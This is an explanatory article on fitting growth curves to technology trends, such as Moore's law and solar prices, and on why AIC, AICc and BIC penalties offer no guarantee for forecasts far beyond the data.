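# Parsimony-Penalised Curve Fits to Technology Trends and the Reliability of Long-Range Extrapolation

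## Technology trend curves and what extrapolating them assumes

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. Researchers have applied it to the price of solar panels, the speed of computer processors, the fuel efficiency of passenger aircraft and the height of concrete skyscrapers. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review work on all four in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* and note that success depends on selecting a suitable curve. This is difficult because several quite different curves can fit the same measurements.

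### Trend series and the logarithmic scale

A technology trend series is a list of dated measurements of what a technology costs or how well it performs. Many series record unit cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of 53 technologies, gives the example of solar modules, which cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Other series record performance per dollar, such as the calculations per second that a dollar buys. This is the inverse of unit cost, so halving the cost of a calculation doubles the number of calculations per dollar.

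A record series keeps only the measurements that beat every earlier one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used six of these, for data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured with and without dividing by cost. They chose records because historical data have many gaps, and a record series requires finding only the best machine of each period. A record series of performance can never fall. The storage series also spans technologies that have little in common, from punch cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks, so extending it assumes inventions that nobody has yet made.

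Whether there is a trend to extend can depend on the choice of measure. Rieber and a co-author point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising because manufacturers moved to chips with several cores. Not all technologies improve. Farmer and Lafond found that the inflation-adjusted price of coal had fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had generally risen.

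Forecasters usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary scale that reached $1,910, every solar price below $19 would lie in the bottom hundredth of the chart, and decades of progress would look like a flat line. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The line bends upward when growth speeds up and downward when it slows.

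### Five functional forms

A functional form is a type of curve whose parameters, the adjustable numbers in its formula, have not yet been estimated. The forms that matter here differ most clearly in whether and how the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, changes. In the formulas below, y(t) is the level at time t, "log" is the natural logarithm, and 0.693 is approximately log 2.

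**Exponential.** The formula is

y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

where y₀ is the starting level and k the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/k and never changes. The best-known case is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year and in 1975 revised the period to two years. For a falling cost k is negative and the doubling time becomes a halving time: solar modules, which since 1980 have become about 10% cheaper each year, halve in price about every six and a half years. Steady doubling is a more drastic process than its straight line suggests. As *What Next?*, an essay on research goals for computing, observes, each doubling period adds as much capacity as the whole of history before it.

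**Piecewise exponential.** Here the growth rate changes abruptly at a date τ:

log y(t) = a + bt up to τ, and a + bt + c(t − τ) afterwards

The doubling time is 0.693/b before the break and 0.693/(b + c) after it. On a logarithmic chart the curve is two straight lines joined at a corner. Growth can speed up or slow down at the break. Rieber quotes a computer-architecture textbook on DRAM, the working memory of computers. For 20 years manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. A curve of this kind describes such a history well enough, but it contains no rule for when the next break will come. Nagy and colleagues expected it to forecast poorly because a forecaster who admits two trends has no grounds for ruling out a third.

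**Double exponential.** The growth rate itself grows exponentially:

log y(t) = a + e^(b + ct)

When c is positive, the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so the level stays finite at every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed this form for information technology.

**Hyperbolic.** The simplest formula is

y(t) = C / (T − t)

where C sets the scale and T is the singularity date, at which the denominator reaches zero and the level becomes infinite. The next doubling always takes half of the time that is left before T, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible version, which amounts to raising T − t to an adjustable power. Each doubling then takes some other fixed fraction of the previous one, but the curve still reaches infinity at T.

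**S-shaped.** The most common version is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the date when the level reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/k. The doubling time then lengthens, and from t₀ onwards the quantity never doubles. Tsai and colleagues list several related curves in use, including the Gompertz, Bass and Richards curves.

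"Superexponential" is the common name for growth whose doubling time shrinks. It names no single curve: the hyperbola and the double exponential both qualify, and they imply very different futures. What separates them is how strongly growth feeds on itself. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

in which X is the stock of knowledge, X′ the speed at which it grows, and g a constant. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows in proportion to itself and the result is an exponential. If φ is greater than 1, by however little, the result is a hyperbolic trend with a singularity date. Kurzweil's argument for the double exponential assumes that knowledge speeds up its own growth while the resources for computing grow exponentially on their own account. Sandberg doubts the second assumption. If growing knowledge also increased those resources,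 he argues, the same equations would have a singularity after all.

Sandberg thinks that the physical impossibility of an infinite level is not enough to rule out the hyperbola. Newton's theory of gravity also has mathematical singularities, and physicists take them to mark the limits of the theory's validity while still using it elsewhere. A hyperbola may likewise describe growth up to the present quite accurately and fail at some point before T. That defence is reasonable, but a forecaster cannot tell from the curve how long before T it will fail.

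Sources disagree about whether technologies normally improve exponentially or along S-shaped curves. The textbook chapter *Growth Models* says that exponential growth usually meets some physical, economic or social limit, and that technological capabilities more commonly follow S-curves. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) says that long-term improvement is exponential and that S-curves describe only short segments of it. It cites a study of photolithographic alignment, a step in printing circuits onto chips, in which performance flattened only temporarily. To some extent the two sources measure different things, because a single design reaches its limits but a series of records for the whole field continues with the next design. Sandberg reports a proposal by Meyer and Vallée that a long hyperbolic trend is made up of smaller logistic (S-shaped) curves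 for individual technologies. If that is right, the shape of a trend depends partly on how broadly the forecaster defines the technology, and a forecast for a broad field assumes that successors will keep arriving on time.

### A worked example

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years. After 20 years it has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level. After 40 years it has doubled twenty times, to about a million times its starting level. The quantity grows forever but is finite at every date.

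Now suppose that the first doubling takes two years and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 2 years, 1.8 years, 1.62 years, and so on. These numbers form a geometric series, in which each term is 0.9 times the last, and the sum of infinitely many terms is

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 years

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years. The level at year t is its starting value times (1 − t/20)^(−6.58), a hyperbolic trend with a singularity at year 20. In Sandberg's equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 1.15, so a φ modestly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity.

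| Years from start | Level with a constant two-year doubling time | Level when each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 32 | 96 |
| 15 | 181 | about 9,100 |
| 18 | 512 | about 3.8 million |
| 20 | 1,024 | infinite |

The starting level does not enter the sum, so the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether the quantity begins at a nanosecond or at a year. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, makes this point against a forecast of AI progress that used the 10% rule. The forecasters have since replaced the model, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. Small changes in the rule's wording also matter. If the doubling time shrinks by 10% every year, instead of with every doubling, the trend is a double exponential. It goes through about 34 doublings in the first 20 years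 but never reaches a singularity.

The two curves differ by about 8% after four years (the first row of the table), and a constant doubling time of 1.9 years would close nearly all of that gap. Someone with four years of slightly noisy data could not tell which process had produced them, yet the two forecasts for year 18 differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

### Inside and outside the data

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to estimate it. Out-of-sample accuracy is how closely the curve predicts data that the forecaster did not use, either to estimate the curve or to choose it. The course notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeat the statistician Chris Chatfield's warning about ways to make a forecast look better than it is. One is to fit several models, see which best predicts the data held back for testing, and then present its score on those data as a test.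 That score does not measure out-of-sample accuracy, because the forecaster used the same data to choose the model.

Forecasting slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, note that a model with enough parameters can always fit its data perfectly. Take ten yearly measurements that scatter around a straight line. A polynomial with ten coefficients will pass through every one of them, but in the eleventh year it may land far above or below the line. This is called overfitting, because the curve has followed the accidental scatter of the data as if it were part of the trend. The straight line forecasts better even though it misses most of the points. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* concludes that the size of the errors left over from a fit does not reliably indicate how large the errors in real forecasts will be.

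Interpolation means estimating a value at a date between observed dates, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. An interpolated value has data on both sides, so the choice of functional form usually makes little difference to it. An extrapolated value has data on only one side, so it depends much more on the form. When Nagy and colleagues fitted four forms to each of their six series, the curves stayed close together over the years with data and diverged widely afterwards.

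Overfitting is therefore only one way an extrapolation can go wrong. A curve with few parameters that fits no noise may still have the wrong form, or the right form for a process that is about to change. Farmer and Lafond expect some misfit of this kind in anything as complicated as technological improvement, and give it as a reason for testing forecasts out of sample.

How much the choice of curve form matters varies with the forecast horizon, which is how far a forecast reaches beyond the last data point. A forecast is long-range when its horizon is about as long as the data record or longer. Many of the series that Farmer and Lafond collected contain only 15 or 20 points, and with 20 yearly points, a forecast 20 years ahead is already long-range. Methods are often tested over shorter horizons. In one exercise that Tsai and colleagues describe, researchers fitted a growth curve to 30 years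 of patent counts and scored it on the next five. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises that forecasters should ideally test a method in the situations in which they will use it, and a five-year test is a poor check on a method meant for 30-year forecasts.

Forecasters commonly guard against overfitting with a parsimony penalty, which worsens a curve's score for each extra parameter it uses. Nagy and colleagues applied two such scores, AIC and BIC, to their curves but still warned that the in-sample fits were unreliable. What does a parsimony penalty protect against? Does a good score under the penalty support a forecast decades beyond the data? When a trend bends upward on a logarithmic chart, how can a forecaster tell whether the acceleration is real?

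## How AIC, BIC and related penalties limit overfitting

Nagy and colleagues scored their curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each adds a penalty for parameters to a measure of in-sample misfit, and the curve with the lowest total is selected. The two penalties come from different arguments, which show what each is meant to prevent.

### Why an extra parameter never worsens the fit

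Both criteria measure fit by the likelihood, which is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) that a model gives to the observed data. Take yearly measurements of the logarithm of a technology's performance, and suppose that they scatter around a trend with independent, normally distributed noise of variance σ². The log-likelihood is

ln L = −(n/2) · ln(2πσ²) − S/(2σ²)

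where n is the number of points, ln is the natural logarithm and S is the sum of the squared residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the curve. A smaller S means a higher likelihood, so with noise of this kind the maximum-likelihood curve is the ordinary least-squares fit.

Adding a quadratic term, ct², to the straight line a + bt cannot lower the maximum likelihood, because the line remains available as the case c = 0. In practice the likelihood rises, because random scatter almost always has a little curvature for the extra term to fit. The same holds whenever two models are nested, meaning that the simpler is a special case of the more complex. Schwarz (1978) observed in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* that maximum likelihood invariably leads to choosing the model of highest dimension, so it cannot be used to choose, for example, the right degree for a polynomial.

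### AIC: the fit to a fresh data set

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a different target. He set out the idea in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (1973) and again in a paper of 1974. Imagine that the same 20 years could happen again, with the same underlying trend but new noise. A good model is one whose curve, fitted to the first data set, gives a high likelihood to the second. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, write the target as an average over both data sets:

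average of ln g(x | θ̂(y))

Here y is the data set used for fitting, θ̂(y) the parameters estimated from it, x the fresh data set and g the model's probability density. Maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the expected Kullback-Leibler information, which measures the information lost when the fitted model is used to approximate the true process. The fresh data set covers the same years as the old one, so it contains no observation from year 21.

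Nobody has the second data set, so the forecaster has to estimate the target from the first, and the in-sample log-likelihood is too high. A simple case shows by how much. Suppose the true trend is a straight line and the forecaster knows σ². Measured from the true line, the squared deviations of 20 points add up to 20σ² on average. A least-squares line has two coefficients to adjust, each of which absorbs σ² of squared noise on average, so its residuals add up to only 18σ². On the fresh data the absorbed noise is an error in the curve. It adds 2σ², and the total is 22σ². Dividing by −2σ² turns these sums into log-likelihoods, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve:

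| Curve | Coefficients fitted | Average ln L on the data used for fitting | Average ln L on a fresh data set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True line, known in advance | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fitted line | 2 | −9 | −11 | 2 |
| Fitted quadratic | 3 | −8.5 | −11.5 | 3 |

The useless quadratic term improves the in-sample score by half a unit and worsens the score on fresh data by the same amount. Findley (1993), in *The Overfitting Principles Supporting AIC*, proves that for large samples in several broad classes of model, the excess fit gained by estimating parameters approximately equals the accuracy lost on an independent replicate of the data.

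The in-sample log-likelihood thus overstates the target by about one unit per parameter. Subtracting k, which from here on is the number of estimated parameters and no longer a growth rate, removes the bias. Akaike then multiplied the result by −2, for what Burnham and Anderson call historical reasons:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

The noise variance also counts as a parameter when the forecaster estimates it, as is usual, so the straight line has k = 3 and the quadratic has k = 4.

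The bias is close to k only if the model is a reasonable approximation to the truth. Takeuchi's more general version replaces k with a quantity that must be estimated from the data, which takes a large sample to do reliably. Burnham and Anderson consider k a good approximation to this quantity in many cases. Dziak, Coffman and colleagues note in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria* that a model far from the truth usually has such a low likelihood that the exact size of the penalty hardly matters.

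Findley adds that AIC is accurate only on average. The chance error in a single score typically grows with the square root of the number of observations, while the penalty stays the same. Comparisons are still useful because curves fitted to the same data share much of that error. When the best line and the best quadratic nearly coincide, the error largely cancels in the difference between their scores.

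### The correction for small samples

With 20 points, AIC is too lenient. The charge of one unit per parameter treats the noise variance as known, but the forecaster estimates it from the residuals, and the residuals are too small because the curve has absorbed some of the noise. Deviations in a fresh data set then look larger, relative to the estimated noise, than they should. In a regression with normal noise whose model includes the true trend, the overstatement is exactly kn/(n − k − 1) log-likelihood units instead of k. Doubling the difference gives the correction:

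AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Sugiura derived this correction for regression in 1978. Hurvich and Tsai (1989), in *Regression and Time Series Model Selection in Small Samples*, extended it to autoregressive models, in which each value depends on earlier ones. For 20 points and 4 parameters, the correction is 40/15, or 2.7, which raises the penalty from 8 to 10.7. The correction grows steeply as k approaches n. A polynomial with ten coefficients has k = 11, and with 20 points its correction is 33, added to the ordinary penalty of 22.

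Burnham and Anderson advise using AICc, which corrects AIC for small samples, unless there are more than about 40 observations for every parameter of the largest model. A quadratic trend has four parameters, counting the error variance, so it would need more than about 160 points, far beyond the 15 or 20 in many technology series. They blame much of AIC's reputation for overfitting on analysts who left the correction out.

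### The link to leave-one-out cross-validation

Another way to estimate performance on unseen data is to leave some of the data out of the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the forecaster removes one point, fits the curve to the others, records how well it predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that choosing a model this way is equivalent to choosing by AIC when the sample is large and the observations are independent.

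The table above makes the equivalence plausible. For a true straight line and 20 equally spaced points, leaving out each point in turn and predicting it from the others gives squared errors that add up to slightly more than 22σ² on average. This is almost the same as the total on a fresh data set, which AIC estimates by adding a penalty.

Leave-one-out cross-validation mostly tests interpolation, so treating it as a test on new data can make AIC seem a better guide to the future than it is. Of the 20 points hidden in turn, 18 have observed neighbours on both sides. Only the first and last lie outside the remaining data, each by a single year.

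### BIC: the average fit over plausible parameters

Schwarz took a Bayesian approach, asking which model is most probable given the data. The analyst chooses a prior for each model, which weights its parameter values by how plausible they seemed before the data came in. The model's marginal likelihood is its likelihood averaged over that prior. If the models started out equally probable, the one with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable given the data.

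This average already penalises flexibility. A flexible model spreads its prior over many curves, most of which fit badly and pull the average down. The likelihood is high only in a small region around the best-fitting parameters, and that region shrinks as data accumulate. In the standard case its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n, so with k parameters its volume is proportional to n^(−k/2). The log of the marginal likelihood is therefore roughly ln L − (k/2) ln n. Multiplying by −2 gives

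BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

BIC's approximation drops a remainder that stays bounded as n grows and contains nearly all the influence of the prior, so the analyst never has to specify the prior. With 20 points, however, ln n is only 3.0, and the remainder may not be small by comparison. Schwarz's proof also assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, whereas the expected level of a trend series changes every year. For a short trend, BIC is therefore at best a rough guide to the probability of a model.

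AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter at every sample size. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln n, which exceeds 2 from eight observations onwards and reaches 4.6 at 100. Schwarz, who introduced BIC, noted that it favours simple models more strongly than AIC does, increasingly so as the sample grows.

### When the true model is among the candidates

If one of the candidate models generated the data, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 100% as the sample grows, a property statisticians call consistency. AIC is not consistent, because even in large samples it has a fixed chance of choosing a needlessly complex model. If none of the candidates is true, BIC converges on the simplest of those closest to the truth. Burnham and Anderson call this the quasi-true model and warn against mistaking it for reality.

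They think the candidate models rarely include the true one. In their view, most real processes have a few strong influences and many weaker ones, so no candidate is complete, and the best model is one whose detail suits the sample size. AIC aims to select such a model. Hurvich and Tsai found a comparable advantage for AICc, which is asymptotically efficient when the true model has infinitely many parameters.

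Burnham and Anderson compared the criteria in a simulation based on 13 body measurements of 252 men. They built 13 artificial processes that generated body density from these measurements. In the first only one measurement mattered, in the second two, and so on up to all 13. They drew 10,000 samples from each process, fitted all 8,192 possible combinations of the measurements to each sample, and used the model each criterion chose to predict one new case. When one measurement mattered, the average squared error was 2.5 times as large under AICc as under BIC. The two criteria tied when four mattered, and when all 13 did, the error was 26% lower under AICc. The new cases came from the same population as the samples, so the experiment tests the kind of prediction the criteria were designed for but does not test extrapolation.

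Technology trends are probably among the complicated cases, since no one expects a price to follow an exponential exactly. That favours using AICc to choose a curve that describes past data, although 20 data points can support very little detail under either criterion.

### Reading differences and Akaike weights

The score of a single model has no meaning by itself, because it contains arbitrary constants. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the paper on *RobustiPy*, a statistics package, limits such comparisons to models with the same response variable, likelihood family and sample. A forecaster therefore cannot directly compare the AIC of a curve fitted to prices with that of a curve fitted to the logarithms of prices, or the AIC of a fit that starts in 1956 with that of one that starts in 1980.

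Let Δ be a model's AIC minus the lowest AIC in the set. Burnham and Anderson offer rules of thumb. A model with Δ up to 2 has substantial support, one between 4 and 7 has considerably less, and one above 10 has essentially none. The Akaike weight puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

weight of model i = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the models

If two models differ by 2 in AIC, their Akaike weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If they differ by 10, the better one has about 148 times the weight of the other. Burnham and Anderson read a weight, somewhat loosely, as the probability that the model is the best approximation in the set. The weights add up to 1 even when every candidate is poor.

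When AIC is used to compare a straight line with a quadratic, it can give the quadratic a much higher weight than it can ever give the line. Since the quadratic never fits worse, its AIC can exceed the line's by at most 2, so the line's weight cannot exceed 0.73, however many data points there are and however straight they lie. With 20 points, the limit under AICc is 0.83. The quadratic's weight can approach 1 if the data curve strongly enough. A quadratic weight of 0.3 under AIC is therefore close to its minimum of 0.27 and is no evidence of acceleration.

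Whether the weights can be treated as probabilities is also disputed. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that they imply a prior strongly in favour of complex models, sometimes to the point of virtually ignoring all the others. Burnham and Anderson derive the same prior but defend it because larger samples can support more parameters. By their formula, each extra parameter multiplies a model's prior probability by √n/e, which is about 1.6 for 20 observations and 11.6 for 1,000. The objection therefore has less force for short technology series than for large data sets.

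The weights can be used to average the models' predictions. In the body-measurement simulation, the weighted average of all the models' predictions had a smaller squared error than the single best model in every comparison, by 3% to 27%. Averaging at least keeps a forecaster from assuming that a model with a slightly better score is certain to be the best.

### A 20-point example

Suppose a technology's underlying trend is exactly exponential. A forecaster has 20 yearly measurements whose logarithms scatter around a straight line with independent normal noise of constant variance. She fits both a line, a + bt, and a quadratic, a + bt + ct², to the logarithms. If she chooses the quadratic and c is positive, she will report a superexponential trend that does not exist. How often will each criterion lead her to choose the quadratic?

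Dziak and colleagues point out that comparing scores for nested models like these is algebraically the same as a significance test. AIC selects the quadratic when ln L rises by more than 1, and BIC when it rises by more than half of ln 20, or 1.5. A conventional test at the 5% level requires a rise of 1.92, as Lancaster University's *Model Choice* explains. If the true trend is straight, then in large samples twice the rise in ln L is distributed approximately as the square of a standard normal variable (chi-squared with one degree of freedom). AIC therefore wrongly selects the quadratic when a standard normal variable lies more than √2, or 1.41, from zero, which happens 15.7% of the time. For BIC the limit is √3.0, or 1.73, and the rate is 8.3%.

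These rates are large-sample approximations, and 20 points are not many. Since the noise is normal, the exact rates follow from the t-distribution with 17 degrees of freedom, and they are somewhat higher:

| Criterion | Required rise in ln L | Required fall in squared residuals | False bends, large-sample approximation | False bends, exact for 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
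| BIC | 1.50 | 13.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| AICc | 1.58 | 14.6% | 7.5% | 10.6% |

These figures do not depend on how fast the technology improves or how noisy the measurements are. Because the noise is symmetric, half of the false bends point upward, so in the large-sample approximation AIC selects a spurious superexponential trend in about 8% of such series and BIC in about 4%. At this sample size, AICc is slightly stricter than BIC. With 100 points, BIC becomes the stricter of the two, because its rate of false bends falls to about 3% while AIC's stays at 16%.

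The unneeded terms that AIC accepts also do more harm than the average useless parameter. In a linear model with known noise variance, Findley's matching of overfit and lost accuracy holds in each individual sample, so the more a spurious bend improves the fit, the more it harms predictions for a fresh data set. An unneeded quadratic term lowers the log-likelihood of fresh data by half a unit on average, but AIC accepts one only when it raises the in-sample log-likelihood by more than 1. The terms it wrongly accepts lower the log-likelihood of fresh data from the same 20 years by about 1.8 units on average. A forecast for year 40 would magnify the damage, since the quadratic term grows with the square of time.

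### What the penalty counts

The penalties work well against needlessly flexible curves, provided the forecaster uses the right one, such as AICc for a short series. If a polynomial with ten coefficients replaces the quadratic in the example, plain AIC selects it over the true straight line in 26% of samples, because AIC relies on a large-sample approximation that is inaccurate with so many parameters and so few points. BIC selects the polynomial in 6% of samples, and AICc in about 0.03%.

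Penalties have a harder time excluding a few extra parameters, especially when several of the candidate models are wrong. *The LMSz method*, a study of growth charts for children with rare disorders, tested its selection procedure on purely random normal data. BIC chose the correct model, which had no added structure, 97% of the time, while AIC chose it only 53% of the time.

The penalty depends on the number of parameters and, for BIC and AICc, on the number of data points, but not on the shape of the curve. Dziak and colleagues note that when two models have the same number of parameters, every criterion of this kind selects the one with the better in-sample fit. The exponential and the simplest hyperbola each have two parameters, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the exponential. AIC and BIC compare only the in-sample fits of the two curves, however much their long-range forecasts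 differ.

The criteria also do not penalise the search that produced the candidate models. Burnham and Anderson recommend choosing a small set of models in advance on scientific grounds, and report seeing analysts fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200 observations. If someone tries a dozen functional forms and several starting years, then publishes the AIC of the best one, that AIC penalises only the two or three parameters in the chosen formula.

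## Why a penalised fit gives no guarantee beyond the data

AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would match new measurements from the same years, but a forecast has to match measurements from later years. By then, an error too small to notice within the record can grow large enough to determine whether the forecast is accurate. The 20-point example shows how quickly such an error grows.

### What a slight bend does to a forecast

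Suppose that the measurements scatter around their trend with noise of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, so that a typical point lies about 35% above the trend or 26% below it. Let u be the number of years from the midpoint of the record, so that u runs from −9.5 in year 1 to 9.5 in year 20. If the forecaster fits a line and then a quadratic, the quadratic minus the line is

c(u² − 33.25)

where c is the estimated curvature and 33.25 is the average of u² over the 20 years. The average appears because least squares gives both curves the same average height over the record. If c is positive, the quadratic runs below the line in the middle of the record and above it at both ends.

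AIC selects the quadratic only if the extra term raises ln L by more than 1. The squared gaps between the curves add up to 17,556c² over the 20 years, and if the forecaster knows the noise variance σ², the rise is this sum divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.3, c must therefore exceed √(0.18/17,556), or about 0.0032. Estimating the noise from the residuals barely changes this threshold. The table compares the two curves at the threshold. Its last column gives the line's 95% band as a factor above and below its forecast, which the discussion of error bands below explains.

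| Year | Gap in log units | Quadratic divided by line | 95% band of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 (middle of the record) | −0.11 | 0.90 | factor of 1.8 |
| 1 or 20 (ends of the record) | 0.18 | 1.20 | factor of 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 1.8 | factor of 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 3.0 | factor of 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.68 | 14.6 | factor of 2.5 |

Within the record, the curves never differ by more than 20%, which is less than the typical scatter of a single point. Ten years after the record ends they differ by a factor of three, and after twenty years by a factor of about 15. These ratios are the same for fast and slow technologies. If the line has a doubling time of two years, the quadratic's doubling time shrinks from 2.4 years at the start of the record to 1.7 at its end, and to 1.3 by year 40.

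If the true trend is the line, a false bend of this size lowers the log-likelihood of 20 new measurements from years 1 to 20 by 1 unit in total. The same bend lowers the log-likelihood of a single measurement in year 40 by 40 units. AIC's penalty accounts only for the loss within years 1 to 20.

If the true log trend is a quadratic, a fitted line predicts better on average only when the true curvature is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, here 0.0023. This rule is the same for year 40 as for year 20, so a distant forecast does not always call for the line. The error from choosing the wrong curve, whether line or quadratic, grows with the forecast distance. If the true curvature is 0.0032, a forecast from the line will be too low by a factor of 15. But the rule assumes that the true trend is a line or a quadratic, and the AIC score does not establish that.

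### Uncertainty about the functional form

Forecasters usually calculate an error band on the assumption that their model is correct. The line's band in the table allows for noise in the new measurement and for uncertainty about the line's level and slope. In year 40 the band extends to 2.5 times the line's forecast, but the quadratic's forecast is almost 15 times the line's. The two curves have equal AIC scores at this threshold, yet a reader who saw only the line and its band would not know that a curve with the same score lay far outside the band.

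The quadratic's band for year 40 extends by a factor of about 46 in each direction. The line's band is much narrower because the line fixes c at zero and so leaves out the uncertainty about it. *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) uses such a pair of curves to show that simplicity can mean opposite things. The line has fewer adjustable parameters, but it makes the stronger claim, since it amounts to the quadratic plus the assumption that c = 0. That assumption has little effect on the fit within the record but a large effect on the forecast for year 40.

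Even a factor of 46 covers only the uncertainty within one family of curves. Suppose the technology really follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is 100 times its level in year 20, and it has so far doubled every two years. In year 20 the logistic is about 1% below the exponential, too little to detect in data with 35% noise. By year 40 the exponential is about 11 times too high.

Averaging the models' forecasts does not solve this. At the AIC threshold the line and the quadratic each get a weight of one half, and any weighted average of their forecasts lies between them. If the logistic is true, the line's forecast is about 11 times too high and the quadratic's about 160 times, so no choice of weights can give an accurate forecast. Adding a logistic to the set would help somewhat, but the measurements are so far below the ceiling that the fitted ceiling could land almost anywhere above the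 data. Averaging did well in Burnham and Anderson's simulation, but the simulation did not test extrapolation.

Spanos (2006), in *The Curve-Fitting Problem, Akaike-type Model Selection, and the Error Statistical Approach*, objects that procedures like AIC rank whatever curves the analyst supplies but have no criterion for when a curve is adequate. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, asks what model selection is for when every candidate is known to be systematically wrong. A wrong model can still summarise the past well if its errors on past data are small, but it forecasts well only if its errors also stay small in years that nobody has observed.

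### Forecasting as covariate shift

In a regression on a trend series, the input variable, or covariate, is the date. Covariate shift means that the inputs used for prediction have a different distribution from the inputs in the data, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Every trend forecast is an extreme case, because all its dates are later than the observed ones. Moll, Steel and Montgomery, in *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, point out that AIC assumes the fitted data and the predicted data come from the same probability distribution. They think scientists and philosophers often overlook this assumption, and their case study from ecology leads them to doubt that it holds for predictions about future observations.

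There is a partial remedy. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gives more weight to observations that resemble the cases to be predicted. Suppose that 10 of 100 observed machines are large, but half of the machines in the target population are. Each large machine then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each small one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In general

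w(x) = density of x among the cases to be predicted / density of x among the observed cases

and the analyst chooses the parameters θ that maximise

Σ w(xᵢ) · ln g(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The weights make the weighted log-likelihood of the observed cases equal, on average, to the ordinary log-likelihood of the same number of target cases. If the model is only an approximation, weighted fitting therefore makes it most accurate where the predictions will fall, rather than where the data are dense, as ordinary fitting does.

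The weights also make the estimates noisier, since a few heavily weighted observations dominate them. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira therefore uses weights between equal ones and the full ratio. He chooses them with a variant of the information criterion that estimates expected loss on the target population, whereas AIC estimates it on new data from the observed population. He shows that equal weights are best in large samples if the model is correct. The line and quadratic above follow the same pattern. As long as one of them is true, moving the target to year 40 makes a wrong choice produce larger errors but doesn't change which choice is better on average. Covariate shift becomes a problem for the fit itself when the functional form is wrong.

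Reweighting requires some observations that resemble the target, and a forecaster in year 20 has none from year 40. Each observed year has a density of 1/20 in the data and zero in the target, so its weight is zero. The weighted log-likelihood is then zero for every curve, so the forecaster cannot use the criterion to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

Many forecasters give recent years more weight, which is sensible if the trend has been changing. This improves the fit around year 20 but supplies no information about year 40, and it makes the curvature harder to estimate. Dropping the first ten of the 20 years makes the standard error of c almost six times as large.

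A change of variable can appear to restore the overlap. The forecaster can study the yearly steps in the logarithm, rather than how the level depends on the date, and treat the step from year 39 to year 40 as another draw from the distribution that produced the earlier steps. The past steps are then relevant to the future only because she has assumed that the distribution stays the same. Maindonald, in *The Role of Models in Predictive Validation*, makes the general point that any assessment of predictive accuracy, theoretical or empirical, assumes some mechanism connecting the predictions with the population they are about.

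### Forster and Sober on predictive accuracy

Much of the argument about what AIC can justify took place in philosophy. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used it to answer the old question of why a theory's simplicity should count in its favour. It is hard to show that nature is simple, but they argued that simplicity matters because it guards against overfitting, and that Akaike's theorem shows how much fit a scientist should give up to remove one parameter. The book chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* describes this as "quite a revelation" for philosophers, who had tended to see simplicity as an abstruse notion that no mechanical rule could capture.

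Forster and Sober named the quantity that AIC estimates "predictive accuracy", but the theorem covers something narrower than forecasting. In *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science* (2002), Forster accepts that Akaike's explanation is limited to interpolative accuracy. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success* (2006), he uses the example of observations of a planet and explains that the imaginary new samples that define AIC's target all come from the same segment of the planet's path as the original observations.

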